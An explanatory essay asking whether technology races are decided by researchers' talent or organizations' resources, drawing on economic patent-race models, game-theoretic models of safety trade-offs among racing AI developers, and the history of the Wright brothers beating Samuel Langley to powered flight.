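# Do technology races reward the most capable researchers or the best-resourced organizations?

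## What it means for talent or resources to win a race

A technology race is a contest in which several groups pursue the same technical goal and being early brings a large reward. Rival groups raced to achieve powered flight and to sequence the human genome, and the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are racing now. People who study these races disagree about what decides them. Some credit the skill of the researchers, while others credit money and the equipment, data and staff it buys.

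Anyone forecasting which AI developers will lead in a few years has to decide how much weight to give to computer chips and how much to scientists. The answer also matters for safety, because the leaders' priorities will govern much of the work, including its safety culture. Safety culture is the set of habits, incentives and rules that decide how an organization acts when safety conflicts with speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. An early lead may also be hard to reverse. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who argues that AI systems can eventually help build better ones, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a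 durable advantage". Amodei's company is competing in this race, but if his prediction is even partly right, the causes of an early lead matter more in AI than they did in earlier races.

### Talent, resources and organization

Talent means the skill and judgment of the people doing the technical work. A talented researcher picks a problem that can be solved, or designs an experiment that answers in a week a question that would take a colleague three months. Resources means money and the equipment, computing power, data, factories and headcount it buys. Headcount belongs with resources because a rich organization can hire a thousand competent engineers without employing one exceptional scientist. Money also buys talent, up to a point, since a rich employer can outbid a poor one for the same person. But two organizations with equal budgets can employ people of very different ability, so it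 still makes sense to ask what talent contributed.

Credentials are a poor measure of talent. Prizes, famous employers and long publication lists partly reflect skill, but also luck, seniority and past funding. They also attract money, so a celebrated founder may help a company mainly by making investors willing to pay for its equipment. Researchers often become famous because their group won, in which case it is circular to explain the victory by the group's famous researchers.

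A third possible cause is organization: management, focus and the freedom to act. If two laboratories have equally able scientists and equal budgets, but one takes six months to approve the purchase of an instrument, the other will probably finish first because it is better organized. *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management* (Teece, Pisano and Shuen, 1997) argues that a firm's advantage rests on its distinctive ways of coordinating and combining what it has, which depend on its assets and past choices.

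Quantitative studies have trouble separating the three causes. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models AI progress as the product of capital, labor and an unobserved productivity term. It measures labor as the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research, so the productivity term includes unusual skill, good management and everything else that capital and headcount fail to capture. Whitfill and Wu had a similar difficulty with their data on four AI laboratories. Their staff figures do not separate researchers from operations and product employees, and their model treats all labor as equal in quality. Studies of this type can estimate the effect of having more staff, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of having better staff.

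### Three finish lines

Winning a technology race can mean at least three things: being the first to show that the technology works, selling the most of it, or still being ahead years later.

Suppose three groups set out to build a battery that charges a car in one minute. An underfunded university team of twelve chemists gets a single cell to work in the lab. A large carmaker reads the team's paper, hires two of the chemists, converts a factory and within four years sells more one-minute batteries than anyone else. A mid-sized chemical company spends those years developing a manufacturing process that halves the cost. Fifteen years after the paper, the carmaker buys its cells from the chemical company, which leads the industry.

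Talent appears to beat money if the race ends at the first demonstration. If it ends at the commercial lead, the carmaker's factory looks decisive, although two of the original chemists were working there by then. The lasting lead is harder to attribute to either, because the chemical company needed able process engineers, enough money to pay them for years without sales, and managers willing to wait. Much of the disagreement about talent and resources comes from people using different definitions of winning.

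The university team lacked what economists call complementary assets, the factories, sales channels and other means needed to profit from an invention. In *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece bases his account of who profits from a new technology on these assets, the protection that the law and the nature of the technology give against copying, and the emergence of a dominant design in the industry. Where imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets rather than the inventors.

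Marketing research offers some support for this. Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage* describes pioneers with such limited resources that better-resourced competitors quickly enter and win the market the pioneer created. But it also reports that late entrants who bring nothing new do worse than pioneers: fewer of their customers buy again, their marketing is less effective and their sales grow more slowly. Successful late entrants tend to redefine the product, as Apple did with mobile devices after Motorola pioneered the category. So money helps a follower most when it comes with new ideas, and even the commercial lead rarely depends on resources alone.

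Even when people agree on what the race is for, the choice of measure can affect who appears to have won. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a dispute over how to measure the benefit of being first. One recommendation was to consider profits as well as market share, because the first firm in a market will have a large share at some point whether or not it succeeds.

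### Complements and substitutes

Talent and resources are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, as with a telescope and an astronomer. If they are substitutes, a small team of excellent researchers can overcome a poor budget, and a rich company can make up for mediocre ideas by spending more. If they are complements, the scarcer input limits every competitor, and winners will have plenty of both. It then makes little sense to ask which one won the race, except as a way of asking which was in short supply at the time.

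Whitfill and Wu set out respectable arguments for and against treating labor and computing power as substitutes in AI research. Researchers can use less computing power by designing experiments more carefully, or by running small ones and extrapolating from the results, which makes the two look like substitutes. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas at large scale, which is expensive, however clever they are. Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted raw computing power, it came out as a substitute for labor. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, experiments and labor came out as strong complements. They do not claim to know which version is correct, and they had only 27 yearly observations.

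### How developers train an AI model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which pass information through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. In deep learning, engineers run a program that feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors, rather than writing rules for the model to follow. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time.

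Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model practices predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from this one simple process. Researchers usually measure a pretrained model's errors by its pretraining loss, and a lower loss is better.

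Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, scores its attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

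Three OpenAI models show how much training after pretraining can add. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining losses are almost identical, between about 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Pretraining loss alone is therefore a bad guide to which developer is ahead.

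Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is the nearest thing AI has to a standard measure of resources. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, calculate it with a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments in the training data

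A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or six trillion trillion operations. The formula leaves out some increasingly important spending. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing power used while a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

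Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Better training methods and better data raise it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the model in the example above a year later with about 10^24 FLOP.

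Training compute and algorithmic efficiency do not correspond neatly to resources and talent. Some efficiency gains spread across the whole industry and give nobody a lead, so Mertens and colleagues separate shared progress from the advantages of particular developers. They list engineering excellence among the possible sources of such an advantage, along with high-quality datasets and "teacher" models, whose outputs help to train other models. A company can pay for both the datasets and the teacher models. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which use chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes this experimental compute from training compute and notes that it could be a strong complement to research labor. A laboratory with brilliant staff and few chips might therefore discover less than its talent would suggest, and its low efficiency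 would be mistaken for a lack of skill.

Talent alone is not enough to build a leading AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists extensive data, specialized labor and large-scale computing as requirements, and estimates that acquiring them from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Among developers who have already spent that much, what separates the leader from the rest is still an open question.

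### What makes the question hard to answer

One obstacle is reverse causation. Success attracts both money and talent, so either can look like its cause. An AI company whose model sells well raises more capital, buys more chips and receives applications from better researchers. An observer two years later would find a rich company full of gifted people and could credit either the money or the talent for its rise. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge a version of this problem in their estimates.

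Histories help here because they establish the order of events. Letters, accounts and laboratory notebooks can show what a group had before its breakthrough. Statistical studies can look for changes that success did not cause, such as the sudden death of a leading scientist or a grant that went to one of two nearly equal applicants. Measurements of AI models allow a comparison between developers that used the same amount of compute, but they don't show why one of them got more out of it. Mathematical models avoid the problem because the theorist decides what causes what, but their conclusions hold only where the assumptions do.

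Looking only at well-known winners can also mislead. Writers retell the story of the Wright brothers, who beat the better-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight, partly because the result was surprising. Suppose that 100 poor but gifted groups and 10 rich ones enter various races, and that five of the poor groups and three of the rich ones win. Someone who studied only the eight winners would find that most were poor and gifted, even though 30% of the rich groups won, compared with 5% of the poor ones.

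The same error can make boldness look wise, because the groups that gambled and lost are no longer observed. Jerker Denrell, who studied this bias at Stanford, asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had examined failures as well as successes. They said they had not, "because we're interested in success!" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

Correcting the sample can change the answer. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used historical records to identify the first firms in their markets, instead of the popular databases other researchers had relied on. According to UCLA Anderson Review, nearly half of the pioneers had failed and were missing from those researchers' samples, and many of the firms labeled pioneers had not been first. Tuck School of Business' *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership* says that the first firm usually fails early and is forgotten,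 and a later entrant gets the credit for starting the market. Large statistical samples are the best remedy, but a single history can help if it follows the losers of a race as closely as the winner.

That is often impossible, because losers leave few records. In *The Record of Business and the Future of Business History*, Kirsch (2009) warns that the loss of company papers threatens the whole field. Kirsch and Meister, in *Sherwood Archive Project*, consider digital business records more at risk than any earlier kind. Their project set out to preserve the files of failed companies. The available records can also be biased toward failures. In *Archiving and Accessing Email from Failed Companies*, Kirsch, Oard and Vinjumur (2015) point out that surviving firms are unlikely to open their email to scholars, so the records of failed firms may be all that scholars can study.

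AI companies guard their records while the race continues. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders have misjudged even quantities as basic as training compute. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, far less than outsiders had estimated.

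The contest among AI companies in 2025 and 2026 has one advantage over the older cases, because observers could list the competitors before they knew the results. The sample therefore still includes the companies that fell behind. Two years is long enough to show who demonstrated a capability first and whose products sold, but too short to show who holds a lasting lead.

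## What mathematical models of races predict about winners and safety

Around 1980, economists began to describe technology races mathematically, mainly to find out whether competition speeds up invention. Their models cannot show whether talent or money decides real races, but they help identify what a forecaster would need to measure. Later models include the possibility that a hurried team causes a disaster, and they link the size of a leader's advantage to how much care it can take without losing the race.

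### The odds of winning

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms competing for one invention, with the whole prize going to the first to make it. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and the amount it spends sets its hazard rate, which is a constant chance of success per unit of time. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year takes five years on average to succeed. Its probability of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

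Loury's firms differ in nothing, so talent plays no part. To bring it in, suppose that each team's rate follows a simple rule:

rate = a × x^b

Here, a is the team's talent, x is its spending, and b measures how strongly progress responds to money. In one example, a gifted team has talent 2 and spending 1, and a rich team has talent 1 and spending 4. If b is 0.5, both have a rate of 2 and are equally likely to win. If b is 0.8, the rich team's rate rises to about 3.03 and it wins about 60% of the time.

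A team with half its rival's talent must spend 2^(1/b) times as much to keep up. That is about 10 times as much at b = 0.3, 4 times at b = 0.5 and about 2.4 times at b = 0.8. So people who disagree about whether talent or money matters more are partly disagreeing about the value of b. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes, but does not estimate, the equivalent of b = 0.5 for AI research, which means that four times the computing power doubles the pace.

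The example also assumes a spending gap. Suppose instead that both teams can borrow freely, value the prize equally and choose how much to spend. Ignoring interest, an extra dollar raises a team's chance of winning by b × p × (1 − p)/x, where p is its current chance. In a two-team race, p × (1 − p) is the same for both teams, so an extra dollar stops being worthwhile for both at the same level of spending. They therefore spend equally, and the team with twice the talent wins two times out of three. Money has a separate influence on who wins only if one team can't raise as much as it wants, or if one team gains more from winning than the other.

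Talented teams have trouble raising money. *The Role of Financing Constraints in Patent Races* models a race in which investors cannot verify how much effort a firm puts into its research. In the model, a firm's chance of winning rises with the cash and assets it held before the race and falls with those of its rivals. Data on American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999 fit this prediction. The data are weaker evidence against the importance of talent than they appear, since a firm may hold a lot of cash because its scientists did well in the previous race.

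How a team pays for research also affects how it responds to competition. In Loury's model, each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows because its chance of winning falls, but the invention still arrives sooner. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one assumption by having firms pay a running cost until one succeeds, instead of paying mostly at the start. Each firm then spends at a faster rate when it has more rivals, because it has less to gain from letting the race go on.

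Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, combined Loury's model with Lee and Wilde's. In the combined model, each firm buys equipment at the outset and pays researchers until the race ends. Loury's model is the special case in which firms use only equipment, and Lee and Wilde's is the case in which they use only researchers. In a simplified version of the combined model, a new rival leads a firm to use either more of both inputs or less of both, but Vickers could not establish which. We therefore can't assume that a more crowded race will make each competitor spend more.

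### How far money can replace talent

The rule a × x^b multiplies talent by a function of money, which already says something about how well one can replace the other. Economists often use a more flexible formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

rate = [d × T^r + (1 − d) × X^r]^(1/r)

T is talent, X is resources, and d is the weight on talent, between 0 and 1. The number r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how much an organization that minimizes its costs changes its mix of talent and resources when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is 2 and chips become 1% more expensive relative to researchers, the organization raises its ratio of researchers to chips by about 2%. Economists usually call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

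At one extreme, r is 1, the elasticity is infinite, and the rate is a weighted sum of talent and resources, so a team with only one of the two still makes progress. At the other extreme, the elasticity is zero and the rate equals the smaller of T and X, so the same team makes no progress. An elasticity of 1 gives T^d × X^(1−d), which is similar to a × x^b. A team with none of one input still makes no progress, but a team with a little of it can compensate with plenty of the other.

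Real competitors have some of each, so a comparison of unbalanced and balanced teams is more informative. Suppose a gifted team has 9 units of talent and 1 of resources, a rich team has 1 and 9, and a balanced team has 4 and 4. With equal weights, their rates are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gifted team | Rich team | Balanced team | Balanced team's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5 | 5 | 4 | 29% |
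| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 40% |
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 4 | 67% |

The balanced team is the favorite in two of the three rows, even though it has the fewest total units. In the bottom row, doubling the rich team's money would not change its rate, while one more unit of talent would double it. Which AI company looks like the best bet therefore depends heavily on which of Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results on labor and computing power one accepts.

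### Incumbents, challengers and the owners of factories

An established company may have more to gain from winning a patent race than a newcomer does. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued this in 1982 by treating the race as an auction. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 if it gets the new patent. If a challenger gets it, the two firms compete and earn 40 each. The challenger will bid up to 40. The monopolist will bid up to 60, the difference between 100 and 40, so it wins by bidding slightly more than 40. The result holds only if a monopoly earns more than two competing firms combined, which is usually true.

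The monopolist can win even with worse researchers. If its laboratories must spend 15 more than the challenger's to achieve the same result, it can still bid 45 against the challenger's 40. It loses if the extra cost exceeds 20.

Another economist, Stephen Salant, objected that if firms can sell or license patents, the more efficient challenger will make the invention and then make a deal with the monopolist. Gilbert and Newbery replied that a monopolist able to buy the patent could also buy what the challenger used to produce it. Vickers thought that some advantages cannot be bought because they come from accumulated experience or from assets that a firm cannot trade. Much of the disagreement about talent and money is about whether such advantages can be bought. If a company can hire a rival's researchers and get the same work out of them, a talent advantage is worth only what firms would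 bid for their salaries, but if the researchers' productivity depends on the group they worked in, the company will get less work from them than it paid for.

The monopolist's advantage also shrinks when there are several ways into its market. Suppose either of two inventions would let the challenger in. To keep its monopoly, the monopolist would have to win both, at a cost of 40 each. Keeping the monopoly is worth only 60, less than the total cost of 80, so the monopolist lets the challenger in.

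Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion about who invests more. In Reinganum's model, research succeeds at random, at a rate that depends on spending, and the challenger invests more than the incumbent if the invention is good enough to give the winner the whole market. The incumbent's own success would end its profits from the old technology. It can prolong those profits by spending slightly less on research, whereas the challenger has none to protect. The incumbent also loses the extra motive it had in Gilbert and Newbery's model, because the two firms would not compete after such an invention, so the winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing.

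Reinganum traced the disagreement to uncertainty, which Gilbert and Newbery had left out. Vickers considered this overstated, since the two models also differ in who moves first. The auction is equivalent to letting the incumbent commit to its spending before the challenger does, whereas Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery even produced an example with no technological uncertainty and simultaneous choices in which the challenger was more likely to win. Both assumptions therefore matter, and so does the size of the invention. An incumbent has the best prospects when progress is predictable, the improvement is modest and it can commit early. (Josh Lerner later looked at how leaders and followers behaved in the disk-drive industry.)

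In these models, the inventor always gets the prize. Teece argues that the profits may go instead to the owners of complementary assets, such as factories. To add this to the earlier example, suppose an invention is worth 100, but a gifted team with no factory can keep only 25 and must leave 75 to a manufacturer that is racing to make the same invention. The manufacturer gets 100 if it wins and 75 if it loses, so it gains 25 by winning, the same as the gifted team, and the two spend equally on research. If the gifted team has twice the talent, it wins two races out of three, but on average it collects about 17 of the 100 and the manufacturer collects about 83.

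### When a lead discourages followers

The constant chance of success in Loury's model makes a firm's past research irrelevant, as Doraszelski (2003) explains. A team that has worked for nine years without success has the same chance next year as an equally funded team that starts tomorrow. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is not a race, because nobody can pull ahead. When they let firms accumulate progress, a follower competed only if it could jump past the leader. Otherwise it dropped out, even if its chance of winning was almost as good as the leader's.

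In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's model of a race, two players take turns paying to move toward a finishing line, and each can see the other's position. Harris and Vickers worked out how far ahead one player must be for the other to give up. The leader can then continue at the pace it would choose if it had no rival.

The outcome depends on each player's distance from the finish line, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. Talent enters this model as efficiency. A player farther from the line can still deter its rival if it values the prize much more, since the rival knows that any reasonable effort would meet a larger one. A company whose investors will wait ten years for a return has an advantage over one whose investors want it in two, even if both have the same amount of money today.

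Harris and Vickers left chance out of their model. Vickers then included it in a model of a contest where the winner is the first player to get a certain number of steps ahead. The players tried hardest when they were close together. After one pulled ahead, both reduced their effort and the leader became very likely to win. A small early advantage can therefore grow into a lasting one, whatever caused it, unless the follower can leapfrog the leader.

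### How much safety a leader can afford

A leader with no serious rival can slow down, and in AI it might use the extra time for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

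A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

With two teams that can see each other's capability, a short calculation gives the safety of the winner. Let D be the leader's advantage in capability and s the safety level it chooses. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff is then just under s − D, because its project succeeds with about that probability and success is worth 1. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower can expect s × (1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

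s − D ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can maintain safety of D/e, up to the maximum of 1. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving e to 0.5 raises safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Doubling the lead, D, to 0.6 instead would have the same effect. A promise to share extreme profits might reduce e, since losing would then be less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores such a promise using the same model.

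Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
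|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that danger increases the more teams know, but the second row is an exception, and the body of the paper acknowledges such exceptions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, however capable both are. A close second is more likely with more teams, so the public-information figure rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five when e and μ are both 1.

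### Leads that money can close

The D/e formula does not include the source of the lead, so it gives the same level of safety whether a team is 0.3 ahead because of brilliant researchers or because it owns more chips. If that is right, anyone worried about safety should ask how large the leader's advantage is, not whether it came from talent or money.

But the teams in this model choose their safety levels once, after their capabilities are settled, whereas real rivals have time to respond. Suppose the follower can raise enough money to narrow the capability gap from 0.3 to 0.1 before the race ends. With e = 1, the leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 90%. The source of the lead therefore matters, because it affects how quickly a rival can catch up.

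Either talent or resources could give the more durable lead, depending on how long rivals take to catch up. A rival with cash can rent computing power quickly if any is for sale, but a shortage of chips or electricity could hold it back for years. The rival may be able to copy a clever method as soon as it learns how the method works, or hire the people who thought of it. A forecaster would have to estimate the catching-up time case by case.

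Predictions also depend on how reliably a lead brings victory. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the most capable team always wins when capabilities are public. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead sets the leader's chance of winning when neither side rushes at 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the lead and σ is technological uncertainty. A lead equal to σ gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead three times as large gives it 95%. When nobody knows which technical approach will work, even a large advantage in staff or chips may give little assurance of winning.

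Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* challenges the idea that a bigger lead is always safer. Their model has two rival states that gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version raises the chance of winning and the risk of a disaster that harms both states.

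If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower holds back until it catches up. The gap between them then makes the race safer, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. But a follower that is hostile and fairly capable gambles on technology it does not yet understand, because it may lose if it waits. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so in those conditions a tie is less dangerous than a gap. The leader may also deploy early, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

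Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the most powerful version of a weapon has a 25% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker version has a 5% chance. Both states consider 25% too high, so they use the weaker version. If engineers then reduce the 25% to 15%, the states may decide that the powerful version is worth the risk, which would triple the danger from each deployment, from 5% to 15%. Once the states are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements do reduce the overall risk.

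A laboratory experiment gives some support to the prediction that followers worried about losing will neglect safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants in a game have much less to lose than a company or a government, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

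### Whether a shared danger slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a disaster, however large, does not make players more careful. In its model, the disaster harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different answer by letting companies control the danger. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce the risk to itself by pausing. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, but when the risk is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable and restraint can last. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Under restraint,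 the follower races to catch up while the leader goes as far beyond the safety threshold as it thinks worthwhile, then waits.

Secrecy makes such restraint harder to sustain. A company that can develop a system in secret for some time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. *Racing to the Precipice* found that ignorance was safest, but the teams in its model had no chance to observe each other and react.

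Gan tries to estimate how much of the rush to develop AI comes from competition. In the model, three companies race through the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan borrows both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule that set every company's research effort for their joint benefit would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

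Part of the difference arises because each company bears only some of the danger it creates, and part because each wants to beat the others to the prize. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference to the prize if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. These shares come from assumed inputs, not measurements of real companies. Restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly.

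Gan's companies also slow to the safer pace if each publishes its discoveries immediately, because everyone shares the results and no company gains an advantage over the others by going faster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all, because they can still win by cutting corners. In practice, publication comes with delays, and companies keep some of their research private.

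## Powered flight and jet airliners

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who owned a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, paid for their own experiments and won the race to fly the first airplane. They beat Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had government money, a paid staff and the best aircraft engine of the time. People who believe that talent beats money often cite this race, but the United States soon lost its lead in aviation to Europe, where governments spent far more. Half a century after the Wrights' flight, the British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner into service, but Boeing overtook it.

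### Langley's expensive engine

Langley was a self-taught astronomer and, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*, the nation's unofficial chief scientist. In 1896, two of his unmanned steam-powered models flew more than 3,000 feet. The flights made him a popular hero, and two years later an influential friend helped him get $50,000 from the War Department to build a machine that could carry a man. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) reports that by late 1900 his staff included a chief engineer, seven machinists and three carpenters.

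Langley ordered an engine in December 1898 for delivery within three months, but the builder could not get it to work properly. Charles Manly, the chief engineer, took over and redesigned it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* recounts that he needed until March 1903 to get 52 horsepower from a 120-pound engine. The Wrights flew that year with a 12-horsepower engine.

The rest of the aircraft was much worse. Langley planned to enlarge his models about four times in every dimension, which would give 16 times the wing area but 64 times the weight if every part grew in proportion. To keep the weight down, his team built a frame with very little spare strength, and the pilot had almost no control over the aircraft. Langley had also wrongly concluded from his experiments that an aircraft needs less power the faster it flies. The historian Peter Jakab explains this mistake in Air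 & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*.

On October 7, 1903, a catapult on the roof of a houseboat launched Langley's machine, with Manly aboard, straight into the Potomac River. On December 8, the rear wings began to fold before the machine reached the end of the launching rail. Manly blamed the launching gear, but most authorities blame the wings. Even this well-funded project ended for lack of money, because the War Department refused to pay for more tests and Langley turned down investors who wanted to make a business of the machine.

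### How the Wrights learned to control an aircraft

Nine days after Langley's second failure, the Wrights made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. According to Grinder and Cooper, the Wrights had spent less than $1,000, about a seventieth of what Langley spent. That figure excludes their own labor, but even with wages, the powered machine would have cost less than $2,000.

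In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wright and Wright divide earlier experimenters into two schools. Langley and the inventor Hiram Maxim concentrated on engines, while Otto Lilienthal in Germany and several others built gliders. The brothers preferred gliding, partly because they were impatient with people who put "delicate and costly machinery on wings which no one knew how to manage".

Lilienthal kept his balance by shifting his body. The Wrights saw that this could not work for large aircraft, because a bigger wing or a stronger wind increases the forces that upset the machine, while the pilot's weight stays the same. They decided to twist the wings instead, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and produced more lift. The correcting force then also came from the wind, so it grew along with the disturbance.

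Tests of their 1901 glider exposed a flaw in this method. The wing at the steeper angle also met more air resistance and slowed down, so the glider could turn the wrong way. Adding a fixed vertical tail made the problem worse. The brothers eventually solved it with a movable rudder that worked with the twisting wings.

The glider also produced only a third of the lift they had predicted, as NASA explains. Their prediction used a standard formula:

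lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The number k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, represents the pressure of moving air on a flat surface. The accepted value was 0.005, but the brothers concluded it was about 0.0033. This correction lowered the predicted lift by a third, but the glider still produced only half the corrected amount.

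In the fall of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 small wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables of lift were largely correct. The curve of his wings was inefficient, however, so they designed a better one. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright defends the lower value of k partly by citing Langley's measurements. Langley's research thus seems to have helped the brothers with at least this number, although *Invention & Technology* maintains that they owed him no technical debt.

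The Wright brothers made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902. So they had reliable data, working controls and a lot of practice as pilots before they had an engine, whereas Langley's pilot, Manly, had never flown. They designed their propellers by treating each blade as a wing moving in a spiral. The propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley's or Maxim's, which helps explain why 12 horsepower was enough.

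### Skill, credentials and the price of an experiment

Langley's credentials helped him raise money but were a poor guide to whether he could build an airplane. The Wrights had not been to college, yet Invention & Technology calls them engineers of genius, largely because each of their seven aircraft between 1899 and 1905 drew on the lessons of the one before. The race is evidence that skill matters more than credentials, but weaker evidence that it matters more than money.

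Langley could easily have afforded gliders and a wind tunnel, but he lacked the judgment to work on control before power, and he could have bought that only by hiring someone who had it. He bought a powerful engine years before he had an aircraft that could use it, and a houseboat that was expensive to maintain. Every failed launch wrecked his only full-sized machine, while the Wrights could learn from hundreds of cheap glides.

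In the formula a × x^b, with b = 0.5, a team with 70 times its rival's money can match that rival with about an eighth of the talent. Langley's disadvantage in talent may have been even greater, or he may have been unlucky, but it is also plausible that b was low. The experiments that mattered most needed only wood, cloth and a small wind tunnel, so a larger budget did little to speed them up.

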